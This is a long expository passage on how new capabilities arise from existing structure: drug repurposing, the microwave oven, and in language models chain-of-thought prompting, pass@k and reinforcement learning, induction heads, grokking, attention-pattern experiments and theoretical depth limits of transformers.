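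Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017), in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, made a similar count for medicines. They looked up the uses, as of 2013, of 83 new drugs that the US regulator approved between 1998 and 2000. The drugs had entered the market with 151 uses and had since gained another 430. Two coders compared how each drug works and which diseases it treats in its new and original uses, then judged whether each new use was a different function or an extension of the old one. They classified 179 of the new uses, or 42%, as exaptations, none of which required any change to the drug.

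The most extreme case was thalidomide, which went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative. Its makers withdrew it after it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964, a doctor gave it to a patient with a very painful complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate him, and the complication cleared up. Doctors later used the drug for multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and for conditions associated with AIDS. These uses depend on at least seven molecular pathways that no one had anticipated.

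Such versatility is unusual. Of the 83 drugs in the sample, 46 had no exaptive uses, and one had 45, a quarter of the total. The 42% is also a share of the new uses of existing drugs, so it doesn't measure how often medicine gains a function by reusing a molecule instead of making a new one. But reuse accounted for about 95% of the roughly 20 new uses that transformed the treatment of a disease.

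### From radar to the microwave oven

Engineers developed the magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces microwaves, for radar during the Second World War. In the usual story, a Raytheon engineer named Percy Spencer noticed that a chocolate bar had melted when he stood near one. Marsh (2022), in *Always Break Yolks*, traces this story to a 1958 article in *Reader's Digest*. Raytheon built its first microwave oven in 1947. MIT Technology Review's *Melted Chocolate to Microwave* (1999) says the oven used the same tubes as the company's military radar, whereas Andriani and colleagues say Raytheon modified the magnetron for cooking.

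The magnetron tube could heat food before anyone thought of using it that way, but making it practical for cooking took much more structure. Spencer's design had a conveyor to carry food to the microwaves, and the early ovens stood nearly 6 feet tall and weighed around 750 pounds, according to the Library of Congress (2021). They cost about $5,000 and went to commercial kitchens, according to IEEE Spectrum. Microwave ovens first outsold gas ovens in the United States in 1975.

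### Abilities that a prompt brings out

Existing structure can also take on new functions in language models. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of a large OpenAI model, and its accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. They did not change any weights. The model already had the learned structure it needed, and the change was in the surrounding system, where the model now wrote down intermediate results and could refer back to them. Writing them down also gave it more computation per answer.

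It's debatable whether this counts as exaptation. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, so by Gould and Vrba's definition almost everything else people use it for would be an exaptation. But the training text includes many worked solutions, and a model that can carry out a step of a solution will predict the next line better. For arithmetic word problems, then, training does seem to have selected for step-by-step reasoning, which the prompt then elicited.

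### What pass@k measures

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a harder case because it does change the weights. Researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

Most of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

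pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of tries. It fails 256 times in a row with probability 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so it succeeds at least once about 99% of the time.

| Success in one try | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 2% | 28% | 99.4% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1% |

Suppose that reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate from 2% to 60%. If a capability is something a system can do reliably, the model is now much closer to having one. But before training, it would almost certainly have produced a correct solution within 256 tries, so training may have added little to the structure that finds solutions. The word "new" therefore describes the model's reliability better than its solutions. If a program such as a proof checker can recognise a correct answer,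 the untrained model and the checker can already solve the problem together 99% of the time, using more computation. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 256 answers to use.

A high score on this measure can reflect luck, because a model that guesses at random among 100 possible answers will pass 92% of the time at k = 256. As with other tests, a score of zero can't prove that an ability is absent, since the model might succeed once in a million tries.

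### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of tries grew. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 competition mathematics problems.

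| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the AIME 2024 exam at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one of its solutions was sound. They conclude that the training they studied does not add new reasoning patterns and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its scores at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

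*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes the same pattern on a smaller scale. With 64 tries each, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. The account leaves open whether a different recipe, with many more steps and more varied tasks, would do better. The developers of ProRL, one such recipe, say it lets models solve some problems they previously could not.

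There is a simple reason why ordinary reinforcement learning might stay within the base model's range. A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model try each problem several times and gives each attempt i a score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these rewards over all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, they score about +1.73 and the others −0.58, and training shifts the weights accordingly. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (In practice, the software adds a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) At a success rate of 2%, this happens 85% of the time.

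Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what follows from this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 52714 into 27145 and then 57145. Qu taught small language models each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two to four operations in a row. Some models first saw 100 or 300 worked examples of such combinations. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

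| Training before reinforcement learning | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the first row, the model could do both operations perfectly but never combined them correctly, so there was no success to reinforce. In the second, both scores rose a lot, which looks like the creation of an ability. In the third, most of the gain was in reliability. Qu concludes that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

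A test score of zero can miss rare successes. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, failed every test problem before reinforcement learning but scored 47.6% afterward with one try per problem. According to the training logs, it had been able to solve 6 of 2,000 practice problems when given 64 tries at each. Those few successes were apparently enough to start the improvement.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also finds that the starting point matters. Reinforcement learning mostly sharpened a model that had already trained on written solutions to the same questions. Applied directly to a partly pretrained model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The rise in pass@32 is limited evidence of new abilities, because 32 attempts is fairly few. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 2% would lift pass@32 from 3% to 48%, even though the model could already solve that problem occasionally.

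Examining the solutions gives stronger evidence. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. It learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a", one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one would have exceeded the limit.

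The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 tries. It had begun to merge several rules into single steps that it had never seen in pretraining, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits. One shortcut it learned was that "X or (Y xor Y)" reduces to X, since Y xor Y is always 0. Nobody had demonstrated this shortcut and no training problem had required it, but the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits.

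These shortcuts are hard to describe as old solutions that became more frequent. However, the problems are difficult mainly because of the token limit, so a model with a higher limit might have reached some of the same answers by the slower method. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. Models that had rarely seen several reductions in a row never reliably developed them, and showing a model more reductions in total did not help if they were still scattered.

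Reinforcement learning builds on a model's successes, so when a base model has none, they must come from another source. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 tries at each training problem to find the edge of their ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and the models trained on these before starting reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 on mathematics tests was 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The teacher's solutions added outside knowledge, so this does not show that reinforcement learning can create abilities unaided. But so few solutions could hardly have taught the models much mathematics, which suggests that the models already had most of the necessary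 skills.

By late 2026, the two sides had moved closer together. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt by Zhang and colleagues to reconcile them. In their account, reinforcement learning adds capability if pretraining leaves room for improvement and the training problems are hard but within reach. The experiments described here fit that account fairly well, but they used models with at most 32 billion parameters and don't show what much longer training does to the largest commercial models.

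### How much has to change

Gould and Vrba thought that a reused structure would rarely be perfect for its new role and would therefore acquire what they call secondary adaptations, as feathers did once birds began to fly. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that this later modification is a reason to drop the term "exaptation". It gives the example of penguins' wings, which are older structures that natural selection modified for swimming, and argues that describing this requires no new term.

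The distinction is still useful for asking where capabilities come from because it concerns the order of events. If a structure gains a function first and changes afterwards, the change can't have made the function possible. Reinforcement learning on a model that already succeeds 2% of the time follows this order, and the new weights correspond to secondary adaptations. The merged rules in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment don't follow this order, because the model could solve the hardest problems within the limit only after the new procedures had formed.

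Reuse therefore shows that a part can take on a new function without new structure of its own. It doesn't explain where the old structure came from, and something else often has to change, such as a heron's posture, a cell's transporters or a model's prompt. Reuse is also hard to plan. Andriani and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of a product's functions in advance, because they depend on the contexts in which people try it.

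In a trained model, at least, researchers can look for latent abilities before training it further. Qu suggests sampling many complete solutions and testing each component skill separately. If the model has the skills but never combines them, it needs practice at combining them, and if it lacks a skill, it needs new training data. Testing skills separately can mislead, however. Some of Qu's models, which had encountered the digit-adding operation only inside longer problems, almost always failed when asked to perform it alone but used it correctly in some complete solutions.

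## What changes inside a network when a capability appears

Tests like Qu's infer a latent skill from a model's answers. Researchers can also look for the structure behind a skill directly, by saving copies of a network during training (checkpoints) and comparing what its parts do before and after the skill appears. This comparison can test both the scale view and the reorganisation view. If the more defensible form of the scale view is right, ordinary training should build whatever structure a skill requires, without a new architecture. The reorganisation view implies that researchers should find an internal change they can describe briefly, and that this description should predict the network's answers.

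### Heads that continue a repeated phrase

If a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, a language model can predict that "leys" will follow the next "Durs", even if the name never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to pairs of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so "leys" carries a record that "Durs" preceded it. When "Durs" appears again, the later head, called an induction head, attends to "leys" because its record matches, and makes "leys" a more likely prediction. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it does not rely on a stored list of common phrases.

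Olsson's group followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss grew abruptly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. (A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.) Induction heads formed during the same period. The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training and was similar in small and large models. Some predictions got worse, such as the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" in a text where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

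One-layer transformers developed neither induction heads nor the ability. An induction head needs each token's key to carry information about the previous token, which in a standard transformer must come from an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues modified the architecture to let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, one-layer models gained the ability too, and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small, trained attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of earlier text.

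The evidence for large models is weaker. The team removed no heads from its full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints for some of them. Another change during the same period of training, such as the network first learning to combine the results of different layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

Later theory suggests that the formation of an induction head can be described with only a few variables. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified task and a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the head's emergence. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the text's length.

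### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of a compact learned structure comes from a network that adds numbers as a clock does, returning to zero at a set limit. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a limit of 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

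By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds a and b:

1. It converts each number into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
2. It combines the two positions with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This amounts to turning through one angle and then the other.
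3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). The result is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer, because a complete turn leads back to the same position.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

The fourth step is needed because one circle gives too narrow a margin between right and wrong answers. For 60 + 70 with k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

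This description meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard better than almost any other in the field. When the researchers kept only the parts of the network's output that belong to the five circles, its loss fell by 70%, and when they deleted those parts, its performance dropped to chance. Someone who knows the five values of k can therefore predict the network's answers without knowing its individual weights.

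The structure did not appear at the moment the test score jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked its development by taking checkpoints throughout training and measuring how well each one did using only the five circles, and how well it did on its training examples without them.

| Passes through the data | Change inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorises the training sums | Low |
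| 1,400 to 9,400 | Builds the circular method | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loses the memorised sums | Rises to nearly 100% |

Weight decay, a common training setting that continually shrinks the weights, drove the change. It favours the circular method because that method does the same job as a memorised list with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, these networks never learned the general method. The score jumped mostly because training removed the old structure, the memorised sums, after the new circuit had formed. Until then, the memorised sums had presumably outweighed the circuit's answers.

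The network did reorganise, but not at the time the score suggested. It reorganised because training went on for longer, not because the network grew, so scale played a part only in the sense of more computation. However, modular addition is an unusually tidy task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the score would jump.

Failing to find a compact structure in a network is weak evidence that it has none, as research on multiplication shows. Earlier studies of networks that multiply with a limit seemed to find that the networks used every possible frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this apparent messiness came from analysing the network with a tool suited to addition. If the limit is a prime number, every number below it except zero is a power of one particular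 number. With a limit of 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, write them as 3² and 3⁴ and add the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. The network turns out to multiply this way, and its structure, described in terms of the exponents, is about as simple as the one for addition.

### The moment a language model learns to copy

Whether a model of a given size acquires an ability can depend on its random seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models to find what the successful runs have that the others lack. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each from a different seed. Each run had 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

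They tested four simple abilities. In copying, the model sees a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. For in-context repetition, which is the Dursley task with another word, it has to complete "atten" with "tion" after seeing "attention" earlier. In pattern completion, it has to continue a numbered list. In the fourth task, it reads a sentence in which John gives something to Mary and has to name Mary as the recipient.

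Baherwani and colleagues count an ability as having emerged if the correct token is the model's most likely prediction at the end of training. The point of emergence is the first training step at which that token ranks first. They found it by binary search over checkpoints, after checking that models did not go back to a wrong answer later.

All ten models learned the copying example at both 160 and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did. The successful runs learned it at widely varying times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability is continuous, pass-or-fail scoring cannot have produced the jump. But the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run, so the change could still be gradual on a finer scale.

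Several attention heads changed in the same interval. Before it, they spread their attention fairly evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy, much like the pair that makes up an induction head. In the task with John and Mary, one head had put significant weight on John, then moved most of it to Mary.

To test whether these patterns were responsible, the team transplanted them into the model that had not yet learned the task:

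1. They gave the same text to the first checkpoint that succeeded and to the one just before it.
2. For one head in the earlier checkpoint, they replaced the attention pattern with the later one. A head's output is S·V, where S is the attention pattern and V is the information it collects from the tokens. They replaced S and left V and all of the earlier checkpoint's weights alone.
3. They recorded how much this raised the probability of the right token, then repeated it for every head. They ignored heads whose only change was to attend more to the very first token, a common habit with no obvious role in the task.
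4. They chose up to 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all of their patterns at once.

Replacing attention heads in the earlier model made up most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so that model could produce the right answer before it would have learned to. Replacing more heads had a larger effect, and no single head was enough. For the copying task, the model needed both the head that attends to the previous token and the head that copies.

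The transplant is better evidence than two changes that happen together. It shows that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information and lacked only the attention patterns that fetch it. The result is less surprising than it sounds, though, because in a copying task a pattern that points to the right token nearly gives away the answer. The two checkpoints were also adjacent, so much of the other machinery might have formed only a little earlier. The transplant identifies the last missing piece, like the bias in the unfinished XOR network, but it can't show how much had to be built first.

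A single example per task is also too little to establish a "capability". When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying examples on the largest models, the same model learned them at different times. The 16 most important heads for one example and the 16 for another had about six in common, compared with one or two expected by chance. The overlap was ten in one run and two in another. This comparison covers seven of the ten runs, excluding the three that could not copy every example. The structure therefore seems to be partly general to copying and partly specific to particular strings.

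### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task that has one. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits, which is XOR extended to three inputs. The input bits that determine each output bit stay fixed during training, and the model has to discover which ones they are.

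A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in jumps. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped as the model suddenly solved one output bit. During one such drop, two heads that had attended about equally to everything began attending to the correct inputs for that bit. The model solved the bits in a different order when trained with different seeds.

The team then gave the model a hint. To each attention score they added a constant c whenever the output bit depended on that input:

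score(i, j) + c·Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if output i depends on input j and 0 otherwise. The long flat periods disappeared and the model learned the task almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight inputs, a model without the hint made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with it finished in under 1,000. Computing the parity was evidently the easy part.

The number of possible patterns may explain this. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 inputs, there are about 600 million ways to choose half of them and only one way to choose all of them. The results roughly match these counts. At 16 inputs, patterns that used about half of them were the hardest. At 32, the models almost always failed unless each output depended on a single input or on every input.

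Longer texts cause a similar problem even if the pattern is simple. In another task, models had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. When the rows had 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a hint about which cells to attend to, they began to improve after about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

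In both tasks, adding heads reduced a model's final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head gives the model a separate chance to find a useful pattern. This gives the scale view a plausible mechanism, since larger transformers usually have more heads. The useful part of scale also seems to depend on the task. Extra layers helped with the rows of cells when the model had to work out which of many rules applied. On the parity task, a single-layer transformer succeeded, but those with eight or twelve layers failed.

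Training data can also make a capability appear sooner. In a small trial with four seeds, models that first trained on artificial sequences tended to learn in-context repetition sooner, but they showed no consistent benefit on numbered lists.

All the language models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary. The two artificial tasks also differ from induction heads in that the right place to attend depends only on position, not on what the tokens are. The results fit the quantization model, in which skills arrive one at a time, but it is an open question whether something as complicated as writing a proof depends on this kind of bottleneck.

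### Preventing a structure from forming

A transplant shows what a structure can do, but to test whether a model needs that structure, researchers can stop it from forming. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) does this with BERT, a type of transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's heads come to attend to grammatically related words, linking an adjective to its noun or a verb to its object, which the researchers call syntactic attention structure.

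In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared at the start of the drop. Shortly afterwards, the model began to improve on a test of whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Both changes remained abrupt on continuous measures.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ·Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

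L₀ is the usual loss, and γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives to a pair of grammatically related words xᵢ and xⱼ. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention to related words | Loss | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
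| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When the penalty stayed on, the model never showed the usual sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That is a little too strong, since the penalised model still scored 67% on the grammar test, where guessing would score 50%. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty might also have hurt other mechanisms that use information from related words.

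Rewarding the model for more of the attention structure left its grammar score unchanged and made it worse at everything else. Under the penalty, the loss began to fall at around 6,000 steps, as the model learned some other strategy. Lifting the penalty before then still allowed the attention structure to form, and it formed faster, but lifting the penalty too late prevented the structure's sudden rise. The same architecture and data can therefore lead to different internal organisations, depending on which is established first.

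Ordinary models with different seeds also varied in how much of the structure they had, and this variation did not predict how well they performed. Chen and colleagues warn that a structure found in a trained network could be a spandrel, biologists' term for a by-product of growth, like the gaps in a young bird's skull. Their penalty experiment makes that unlikely here, but most claims about structures in trained networks are made without such an experiment.

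When a fall in loss coincides with new syntactic structure, Krakauer and colleagues consider it a candidate for real emergence and compare it to flocking. The complexity of the model's internal representations fits their account less neatly. It fell for most of training, but rose between the appearance of the structure and the improvement in grammar. The model seems to have taken in a lot of new information when a theory of compression would predict that it was simplifying.

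### Changes in the weights as a whole

Some researchers look for reorganisation without identifying a particular circuit. They examine the spectrum of a layer's weights, a list of numbers that describes how much the weights vary in each of many independent directions. If the numbers fall exponentially, halving each time, the tenth is about 1/500 of the first, and a few directions account for nearly all the variation. If they follow a power law such as 1/k, where k is the position in the list, the tenth is a tenth of the first, and many more directions contribute. A power-law spectrum is called scale-free.

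The change in weights that Krakauer and colleagues find persuasive is a shift from an exponential to a scale-free spectrum at the peak of double descent. They credit this finding to work on image networks by Guth and Ménard, which they listed in 2025 as in preparation. In an earlier paper, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), Guth and Ménard found that image networks trained on different sets of natural images learn similar features well beyond the first few layers. So at least some of the organisation in these networks reflects the visual world rather than one particular dataset.

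It is less clear whether such a change is abrupt. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes earlier work by Martin and Mahoney, who saw weight spectra move smoothly through five stages, from nearly random to a power law. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* provides some theory connecting the final stage to good performance on new data, but only for very simple networks. A spectrum could support the claim that a network has reorganised, but it can't show what the network has learned to do, so explaining a capability would still require finding the circuit.

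### Maps and game boards

The most ambitious claim about learned structure is that a network trained only to predict the next token can form a model of the world that produced the tokens. The usual example is the Othello network, which formed a representation of the board from lists of moves alone. It makes sense that training would produce one, because a move is legal only if it captures some of the opponent's discs, which depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

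If that picture is really a "bag of heuristics", as a later study argued, the network works out the state of each square from many narrow rules, each of which applies only in certain positions. One rule might be that if a particular square was played early and its neighbour is still empty, the disc on that square has probably not changed colour. Enough rules like this would usually give the right board, so a researcher who checked only whether the board could be read from the network could not tell them from a general procedure for flipping discs. Krakauer and colleagues add that there was only weak evidence that the network used its internal board to choose moves. The case involved no increase in scale, so it provides little evidence about whether larger networks form better models.

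*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) shows how poor an internal model can be. It examined transformers that produce driving routes between places in Manhattan, and reconstructed the street map that the routes implied. The reconstruction started with the real intersections and no streets, and went through the routes one turn at a time. It added a real street wherever one could account for a turn, and an imaginary street only when nothing else would fit.

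When every route is valid, this generous procedure gives a map consistent with the real one. The map reconstructed from the transformers' routes was incoherent, with streets that ran in physically impossible directions. The researchers also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added, and found that the incoherence could not be explained by a model with a good map making a few slips in writing out its routes.

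The transformers had clearly learned something, since many of their routes were valid. But a driver using that map would probably be lost after one closed road. The modular addition network could handle sums it had never seen because its five circles apply to every pair of numbers. Training is not guaranteed to produce such a general structure when a patchwork of local rules also predicts the next token well. We cannot tell which of the two a network has learned from its score on familiar routes.

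## Whether more size can replace a different arrangement

The Manhattan transformers might have learned a proper map from other data or with longer training. An architecture would face a stricter limit if no choice of weights let it carry out a procedure. Theorists look for such limits by proving what networks with a given architecture can compute. Experimenters measure how much extra computation an older design needs to match a newer one.

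### Problems with many steps in a fixed order

Most of the proofs concern two problems. In graph connectivity, the input is a set of points with links between some of them, and the task is to say whether a path leads from one given point to another. Following a chain of logical implications is a problem of this kind. In state tracking, the input is a starting state and a series of changes, and the task is to give the final state. An example is the shell game, in which a player tries to follow a ball hidden under one of several cups while a dealer shuffles them.

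State tracking is hard because order matters. Suppose the ball is under the first of three cups. If the dealer swaps the first and second cups and then the second and third, the ball ends up third. If the dealer makes the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up second. So counting the swaps is not enough to find the ball, whereas counting the 1s in a string of bits is enough to find its parity.

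A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. The obvious method applies one swap per layer, so a 32-layer model would be able to handle only 32 swaps. To find out whether a better method exists, theorists compare transformers with logic circuits. They have proved that any problem a fixed-depth transformer can solve in one pass, without writing out its reasoning, belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that threshold units can solve in a fixed number of layers, provided that the number of units grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n (such as n² or n⁵). Following five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer.

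The standard conjecture is that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If it does, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups in games of every length or solve connectivity for graphs of every size. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) still treats the conjecture as unproved, so these limits are less certain than the inability of a single threshold unit to compute XOR.

### Doubling the reach in every round

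Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how much deeper a transformer has to be as its input grows. They proved that for both problems the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's size. For connectivity, the method works like this:

1. For every pair of vertices, record whether they are the same vertex or have a direct link. This covers all paths of up to one link.
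2. For every pair i and j, and every possible midpoint k, check whether the record already contains a path from i to k and a path from k to j.
3. If any midpoint works, record that i and j are connected. The record now covers paths of up to two links.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The record covers paths of up to four links, then eight, then sixteen.

The shortest path between two of n vertices has at most n − 1 links, so log₂ n rounds, rounded up, are enough. The same idea works for the cups. The network merges 64 neighbouring swaps in pairs into 32 combined rearrangements, merges those into 16, and has a single rearrangement after six rounds, instead of applying the swaps one after another.

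Each round of the connectivity method takes two layers, and the construction needs another 18 to set up the record and read out the answer. A transformer with d layers can therefore handle n vertices if

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, ⌈log₂ n⌉ can be at most 7, which allows 2⁷ = 128 vertices. With 80 layers it can be 31, which allows about 2.1 billion.

| Layers | Rounds | Largest graph (vertices) | Blank tokens needed |
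|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 32 | 7 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 40 | 11 | 2,048 | 8.6 billion |
| 80 | 31 | 2.1 billion | about 10²⁸ |

Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limit at 80 layers as practically unbounded, but the last column shows that this is true only of the depth. The construction uses n³ blank tokens as scratch space for the midpoints, so the text would become impossibly long well before the model ran out of layers. State tracking doesn't have this problem, and it takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers can follow 64 changes and 80 layers can follow about 262,000.

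Other ways of adding computation are much less effective on these problems. A fixed-depth transformer remains within TC⁰ even when its width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) grows polynomially in n. Under the conjecture, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to solve them. Written-out reasoning also has to grow faster than depth does, because log n written steps leave the model within TC⁰.

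A longer chain of written reasoning does work. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can search a graph step by step if the length of its reasoning can grow as a polynomial in n. They also prove, under a similar conjecture, that a majority vote among many chains of fixed length does barely better than chance, even if the number of chains grows as a polynomial. For example, in a graph made of two separate paths, each 20 links long, the task might be to decide which of two endpoints is on the same path as a third. If each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one vertex, 19 steps are always enough to find the answer, but 9 or fewer give the right answer exactly half the time. In tests with leading open reasoning models, voting was ineffective when the individual chains were too short.

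*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) sketches a transformer of fixed depth that solves connectivity with a width only slightly more than proportional to n. Each vertex's token compresses the list of its links into a short random summary, attention gathers all the summaries into one token, and an ordinary algorithm computes the answer from them. The compression rarely fails. This construction is compatible with the result about width because the two make different assumptions about the small network that processes each token after attention. In Merrill and Sabharwal's model that network has one hidden layer, while in Yehudai's it can compute any function. The network therefore does the sequential work, and if the conjecture is true, it would have to become deeper as graphs grow.

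Extra depth can't always make up for a lack of width either. Yehudai and colleagues also studied the task of finding two vertices that each have a one-way link to the other. When each token contains one vertex's links, a transformer with a width of about √n would need a number of layers that also grows roughly as √n, far more than log n. The task is hard because a lot of information has to move between tokens, not because it takes many sequential steps.

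### What training does with the available depth

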